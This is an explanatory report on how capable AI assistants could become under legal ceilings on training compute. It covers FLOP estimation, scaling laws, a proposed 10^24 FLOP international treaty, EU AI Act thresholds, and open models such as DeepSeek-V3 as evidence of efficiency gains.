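# How capable general-purpose AI assistants can become under a fixed limit on training compute

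## Training compute and what a fixed ceiling buys

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Several proposals for governing AI would set a legal ceiling on training compute, usually between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and ban any training run above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Unlike a ceiling, this threshold may be exceeded if the developer meets extra obligations.

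The quality of the assistant developers could build under such a law depends on what training the permitted operations allow and how much ability developers can get out of each operation.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

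Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not enough to make it an assistant. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, gave three of OpenAI's models the same opening words, "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1, trained in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, produced a fragment of fiction in which Albert takes a phone call from someone named Veronica. GPT-2, trained with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, wrote an encyclopaedia-style biography full of errors. GPT-3.5, trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, gave a short, sensible answer. Bhatia attributes the improvement to scale. Much of it surely is due to scale, but GPT-3.5 had also been trained further as an assistant, so the comparison mixes the effects of scale and assistant training.

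This further training is called post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. People can judge success, or a program can check it, as it can for arithmetic or code. Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training's share has since grown quickly, as developers train models to reason at length before they answer.

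### Counting the operations

For a standard model there is a simple estimate of training compute, which Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

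Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, lists the same figure for the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024. Training that model would be legal under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but would use about seven times the compute allowed under a ceiling of 10^23.

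When a developer keeps N and D secret, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and its utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak it achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another.

A ceiling fixes C but leaves open how to divide it. The same 10^24 FLOP could train an enormous model on little text or a small one on a great deal. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes and fitted their prediction error, or loss, with a formula of this shape:

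L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. With C fixed, N can rise only if D falls, so the best split is the one where moving compute between parameters and data would not reduce the error. The two exponents turned out to be close, so parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the estimate above gives C = 120N², so N = √(C/120).

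The table shows the results of this compute-optimal rule for three ceilings. The chip-hours are for Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, where each chip can do just under 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision at full utilisation. The prices are based on a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
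| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 700,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 7 million | $14 million |

These costs are rough. A developer who gets only 30 per cent utilisation and pays $4 an hour would spend about $37 million at the highest ceiling. But the estimates are about the right size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost about $50 million at the table's rates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that training the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

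So a medium-sized company could afford a run at any of the three ceilings, and a run at the lowest costs about as much as a software engineer for a year. Developing the training recipe costs more than the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of total research spending on compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and a ceiling on each run would still let a company do many small ones.

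### Why real models look different from the table

Few developers follow the 20-to-1 rule. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model above on 1,875 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the recommended ratio. With the same compute, Meta could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, and the loss formula predicts that the larger model would have had a lower loss.

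Developers "overtrain" small models in this way because the rule leaves out the cost of running a model after training. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so the 77-billion-parameter model would need nearly ten times as much compute to run. After about 5 trillion tokens of output, the extra compute would equal that of the entire training run. A popular assistant reaches that total quickly, since it amounts to 5,000 tokens for each of a billion users. A small model also fits on cheaper machines.

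A legal ceiling would make this trade-off harder. Without a limit, a developer can keep the model small and make up the lost quality by training it for longer. At the ceiling, there is no compute left for longer training, so making the model cheaper to run lowers its quality. I would expect developers there to return to larger models trained on less text, at least for uses where quality matters more than price.

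Mixture-of-experts models ease the trade-off. Each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Only those few run, so the N that counts towards compute is the number of active parameters, and the total can be far larger. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the ratio of active to total parameters at roughly 1 to 8 for GPT-4 and about 1 to 30 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public weights. At the second ratio, a model with 91 billion active parameters would have about 2.7 trillion in total.

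Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a model with 8 times as many total as active parameters performs like an ordinary one trained with 3 times the compute, and that the advantage rises to 6 times at a ratio of 30. These are forum estimates that rely on a single paper. If they are even roughly right, this design lets a model trained under a ceiling of 10^24 match an ordinary one trained with several times that much compute. It also needs more memory, because the machines that run the model have to hold all the experts, including the idle ones.

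### The ceilings beside the largest training runs

The leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so every figure for a recent frontier model is an estimate. The latest estimate, which Info Data attributes to Epoch AI, is nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the frontier is roughly 10^27 FLOP, it is 100 times the highest of the three ceilings and 10,000 times the lowest.

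Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the highest ceiling. GPT-3.5 would have exceeded the middle one. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it counted at least 324 above 10^23.

Hardware has advanced even further. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Suppose each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's Blackwell chips manage at 40 per cent utilisation. 100,000 of them would need almost four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, 28 hours to reach 10^25 and 17 minutes to reach 10^23.

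### Getting more from the same operations

Assistants trained under a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can keep improving because the compute needed for any given level of ability keeps falling. Without that fall, they would stay somewhere below GPT-3.5. Epoch AI calls the fall "software progress" and counts better training data as well as better algorithms among its causes. Most estimates put it at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

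Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of a single improvement as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to score 60 per cent on some test and a new recipe needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. A developer who uses the full 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe gets a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 4 × 10^24, which is called the effective compute.

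This arithmetic assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, and Epoch AI warns that it may not be. Some methods could help large runs much more than small ones. In that case, gains measured at the frontier would overstate what a developer under a ceiling could gain.

Post-training offers gains too. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this figure is rough and varies with the benchmark. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

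### What counts as "as good"

All of these comparisons need a measure of ability. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science). Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but they distinguish models less well as scores approach 100 per cent. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on them, or accidentally include the questions in the training data.

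Composite indexes combine many benchmarks into one number, which stays useful longer than a single benchmark but hides a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular areas. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on its Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

Human preference votes come closer to everyday use. On Chatbot Arena, people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models from these votes. But voters reward tone and layout as well as correctness, and they may not notice a confident mistake. A high score on an index doesn't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including the two at the top of its index, tried tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard it expects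 of employees.

Among models of similar date and design, those trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Epoch AI has used these scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 10^24 FLOP; the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI did not test the method on reasoning models, because it expected the relationship between compute and scores to be different for them.

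Training compute and quality are even less closely linked at the frontier. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, but beat it at coding and search. Which parts of an assistant's quality, then, depend on training compute?

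## The proposed international limit of 10^24 FLOP

How much a compute limit would hold back AI assistants depends on the rules that accompany it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full set of draft rules for a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely.

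The draft treaty sorts training runs by size. The costs rest on the same assumptions as the earlier table.

| Training run | Rule | Rental cost at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved methods only | $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | – |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | – |

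A developer planning a run in the monitored band would hand over all its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would check every technique against a whitelist, and either side could refuse permission. The treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP in fields it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

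Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^24 would take five years.

The head of the technical body could change the limit immediately, but only for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that.

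### Why 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, and that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain afterwards. The proposal limits training compute instead because a developer can estimate it before the run begins.

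The institute admits that "nobody knows" how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research unaided. Loss formulas like the one given earlier don't help much, because no one can reliably tell from a predicted loss what the model will be able to do. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving fast. The institute calls its proposed limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts.

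The proposal set the limit below the training compute of the strong models of 2025 to leave a margin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January of that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model released in August, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of that margin allowed for delay, since the institute imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years later. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 in spring 2026, about 15 months after R1's release, and gpt-oss-120B about 18 months after its release. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a run of that size could match R1 only four months after its release. If efficiency gains are as large at 10^24 FLOP as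 at other scales, then even at the threefold rate the limit alone would hold new models below the level of early 2025 for little more than a year.

### Thresholds that only trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act has one compute threshold below this figure and one above it, and both create duties for developers without banning any models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer must document the model and adopt a copyright policy. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

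Both European thresholds allow exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a developer above 10^25 can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A badly set European threshold makes some developers do needless paperwork and lets others escape scrutiny, whereas a badly set ceiling on training compute would forbid harmless models or permit dangerous ones.

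The two kinds of limit also become outdated in different ways. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite pressure from experts and governments. The European threshold therefore covers more models every year as developers use more compute. Under a ceiling, developers can't use more compute than the limit allows, but better methods let them train more capable models within it.

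In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in Congress. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no figure in FLOP. Regulators would then have to judge a model's abilities before anyone had trained it, which is the problem that led the institute to choose compute.

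### What could still improve under the ceiling

Two laws with the same compute limit could affect assistants very differently, depending mainly on whether developers may learn from older and larger models, what counts towards the limit, how much post-training is allowed, and whether research on algorithms can continue.

The draft treaty lets people keep using every model that predates it, whatever its size. The best assistant available would therefore be an old one at first, and new models would matter mainly where they were cheaper or better at a particular job.

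Developers could also use old models as teachers through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The draft's article on training does not forbid this. Inspectors would check data generation, among other methods, against the whitelist, but the institute expects monitored runs to use methods that existed before the treaty, including distillation. If the treaty had taken effect in late 2026, a developer could have used 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, which took nearly 1,000 times as much compute to train, if OpenAI allowed it. No one could have trained a larger teacher after that date.

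An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also started at 10^24 FLOP, but it would have banned the possession and use of larger models as well as their development. Users would have lost their best assistants, and developers could no longer have used large models to train smaller ones, except through text the large models had already written.

How much a teacher model helps also depends on which compute counts toward the limit. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating text with a finished model doesn't change its parameters, so on a plain reading the compute spent on synthetic data (training text that a model writes) falls outside the limit, though the draft has no explicit rule on this.

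For the European Commission's 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers must count the compute they use to generate synthetic data that is not public. This includes data they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, all 100 count. They need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data or the compute used to train a teacher model. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters counts.

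At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, these details could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generates 1.8 trillion tokens, the amount of text that the 20-to-1 rule recommends for a training run of this size. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^11 × (1.8 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the text were private, the European rule would count that compute, which is more than a third of the limit. If the developer also kept only one sample in ten, generating enough text would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the limit before training began. The European rule would not count this compute if the text were public, and on the plain reading of the draft treaty, it would not count in either case.

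Neither set of rules counts the compute used to train a teacher model toward its student's total. A law that did would end distillation from models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, because their students would exceed the limit. Both sets count a low-precision operation as a full one, so developers can't fit more training under the limit by using less precise numbers, which modern chips process faster.

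The draft caps post-training separately mainly because of models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. No one can recall the public ones, so the draft treats any further training of them as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. That limit is 2.5 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

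Even so, the cap of 10^23 FLOP allows a lot of reinforcement learning. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and learning from that token takes about 6N more. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, the cap covers about 400 billion tokens, or 40 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. For a new model trained with the full 10^24 FLOP, the cap is a tenth of the total budget, about ten times the share that was usual until late 2024.

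The draft may also leave a gap, because it caps each post-training run but its articles on definitions and training do not specify whether compute is added up across runs on the same model. If it isn't, a developer could keep improving an old model in runs of just under 10^23 FLOP, as long as the inspectors approved each one. The European rules treat everything the original developer does after pretraining as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For R1, that threshold would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 times the treaty's cap on a post-training run.

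The draft is strictest about research. It would restrict work that greatly increases the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them. It would also restrict research into better AI chips, into training across scattered clusters, and into forms of AI other than machine learning. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

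Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but think it unavoidable. They argue that if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, people could eventually train dangerous models on consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to one estimate they cite.

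The research ban would cover more than training algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes choosing and generating training data, so the rules that restrict work on better training algorithms could also restrict work on better training text. Prompting falls outside the definition because it changes no parameters, but according to the draft's commentary, the ban would also have to cover improved algorithms for running models.

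Monitoring chips would not be enough to enforce such a ban. With 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, a developer following the 20-to-1 rule could train a model of 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A model of that size is large enough to test many new ideas. The draft relies on whistleblowers, embedded auditors and interviews with researchers, and puts the number of researchers at the leading AI companies at about 5,000.

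Barnett warns that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The draft allows existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up progress toward superintelligence by much. That judgement was already doubtful when the institute explained its thresholds, because it reported anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up development inside AI companies.

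If the research ban worked, new models trained with 10^24 FLOP could improve only through better use of known techniques. Without an effective ban, they could keep improving for as long as researchers found ways to get more capability from the same compute.

### How well compute tracks ability

Critics of compute limits object that training compute doesn't predict a model's abilities well enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains this problem but defends compute as one of the best measures available. More compute reduces a model's prediction error smoothly, but abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Fine-tuning can also add abilities with very little compute. Better algorithms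 have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, according to an estimate the article cites.

The article concludes that lawmakers should use a compute threshold to identify models for closer examination, and should keep updating it. The European system works roughly this way, and the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A ban gives regulators no opportunity for this closer examination, except through exemptions.

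The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts much of the criticism, including that a model with better data and algorithms can beat one trained with more compute, and that the effects of post-training and longer reasoning are poorly understood. It replies that regulators can check compute in advance and from outside, and that compute tracks ability more closely when the law also restricts research on algorithms.

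The second half of that reply holds only for the treaty as a whole. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a law capped training compute but did not restrict research, training compute would become a worse guide to ability each year. Even the full treaty would not limit how long a permitted model may reason before it answers.

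## DeepSeek-V3 and other strong models trained with under 10^25 FLOP

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted most of the strongest models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 is among the best documented of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024, with its weights (the trained parameters) free for anyone to use. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is therefore:

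6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the highest ceiling and more than three times the middle one.

According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million. Pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

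DeepSeek-V3's famous training cost is about what one should expect for that many operations. The assumptions behind the earlier cost table give $4.6 million, and DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary. It is surprising, however, that so few operations produced such a good model.

### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

A compute ceiling limits the number of operations, so a method that only saves money or time doesn't help a developer who has reached it. DeepSeek used some methods of this kind and others that reduce the number of operations needed.

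Sparse experts cut the number of operations. All but three of the model's 61 layers each contain 257 experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and picks the top eight, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. Running all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much as training actually used. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters on every token would also have been better. The forum estimate given earlier suggests that a ratio of 18 is worth three to six times the compute.

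Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score. The adjustment affects only whether the router picks that expert. After each training step, the program lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In DeepSeek's tests on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 40 to 46 per cent, but lowered the score on MMLU by a point.

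Compressed attention mainly reduces the memory and computation needed to run the model. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. An ordinary design with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers in each set. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576, from which it can reconstruct the rest, so a long conversation needs about a fifty-seventh of the memory. DeepSeek took this further in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the operations per token of its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent of the memory. These savings matter when training compute is limited because they let a model reason for longer with the same resources.

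DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one very large value can ruin the precision of the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, added up partial results at higher precision, and kept sensitive parts such as the router and attention in their original formats. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training. Using 8-bit numbers would not allow more training under a fixed compute limit, since an 8-bit operation counts as a full one.

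DeepSeek's scheduling also saved chip-hours without changing the FLOP total. The H800 has slower connections to other chips than the H100, and the experts were spread over many machines, so communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the two happened at the same time.

Multi-token prediction helps a model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek added a module that predicts the token after the next one. The module adds roughly one extra layer during training, and the finished model can run without it. On a model with 229 billion parameters, it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.3 to 74.0 per cent. MMLU fell slightly, and the model's prediction of ordinary text barely changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the largest gain amounts to 15 more correct answers. If the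 gain is real, a developer at the compute limit would keep nearly all of it, because the module adds little to training compute.

### DeepSeek-V3 beside the models of its day

The fairest comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, because Meta published both its size and its token count. Epoch AI calculates that it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Every one of its 405 billion parameters is active for every token. DeepSeek ran both models through the same tests before any assistant training:

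| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Error in predicting text, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

The last two rows suggest that DeepSeek-V3 only equalled Llama in general knowledge and was very slightly worse at predicting text. Matching it with less than a tenth of the compute is still a very large gain. The lead in maths and programming probably comes partly from the training data, in which DeepSeek had increased the share of both subjects.

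DeepSeek also compared the finished assistant with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of 2024 that answered without long reasoning, and found them roughly equal overall. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead in maths, behind both on short factual questions in English, and slightly behind Claude on software engineering. Epoch AI estimates that the two American models used 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, again about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total. But Epoch AI inferred these figures from the models' benchmark scores, so they aren't independent evidence of how much compute those scores required.

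DeepSeek post-trained the assistant partly on answers from one of its own R1 reasoning models. The 5,000 GPU hours counted for post-training also leave out the compute used for that model.

DeepSeek's models then improved a good deal with almost no increase in compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 142, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 2025, at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 146. In DeepSeek's own tests of the models before post-training, the smaller V4 model beat V3.2 on most benchmarks, although V4's pretraining took only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

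### Which open models are still under 10^25

The next table lists large open-weight models in order of training compute. For most of them, the developers have disclosed the number of active parameters and training tokens. I took those figures from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4*. The figures for Z.ai's GLM models come from SemiAnalysis. Where training compute can't be calculated from parameters and tokens, or Epoch AI has already calculated it, the table gives Epoch AI's estimate.

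| Model | Release | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | 13 billion × 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion × 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion × 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | 4.8 × 10^24 |
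| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion × 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion × 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion × undisclosed | Probably over 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Epoch AI estimate | 3.8 × 10^25 |

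None of these models would be legal under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large, an American model, comes closest, exceeding it by about a third. Strong open models therefore provide evidence about the highest ceiling but little direct evidence about the two lower ones.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with under 10^25 FLOP depends on what counts toward the total. Its pretraining alone came within 3 × 10^23 FLOP of the limit. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and trained a single model to imitate all of them. Under the rules described earlier, the specialists' training is excluded from the total if they count as teachers. If they count as part of the same model, V4-Pro could well be over the limit.

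Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives 104 billion active parameters. NVIDIA lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. K3's training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for K2 a year earlier. Training it on as many tokens as K2.5 would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus has only 17 billion active parameters, so it would need 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion total parameters, in September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). If it activates the same share of its parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on as much text, its training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6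 Sol on some benchmarks.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, may be the most telling case. It has the same design as GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but received more extensive post-training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index when Kimi K3 scored 57. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 then drew level with K3. Because the GLM model has about 40 billion active parameters, its pretraining would exceed 10^25 FLOP only if it used more than 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai's post-training compute is unknown and could be large. Even so, GLM-5.3 probably started well under the 10^25 limit and caught up with K3, which probably exceeded it.

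### How far open models trail the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. The lag had been about three months in October 2025. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model was three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning.

The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

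Expressing a difference in ability as a lag in months can make it look small. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

These figures don't measure how much a compute ceiling would hold models back, because some open models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is far over that limit, as is NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 is probably over it too, and according to codepointer, it was well ahead of every other open model on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. Measuring the lag with K3 as the best open model would therefore understate the lag of models allowed under a 10^25 FLOP ceiling.

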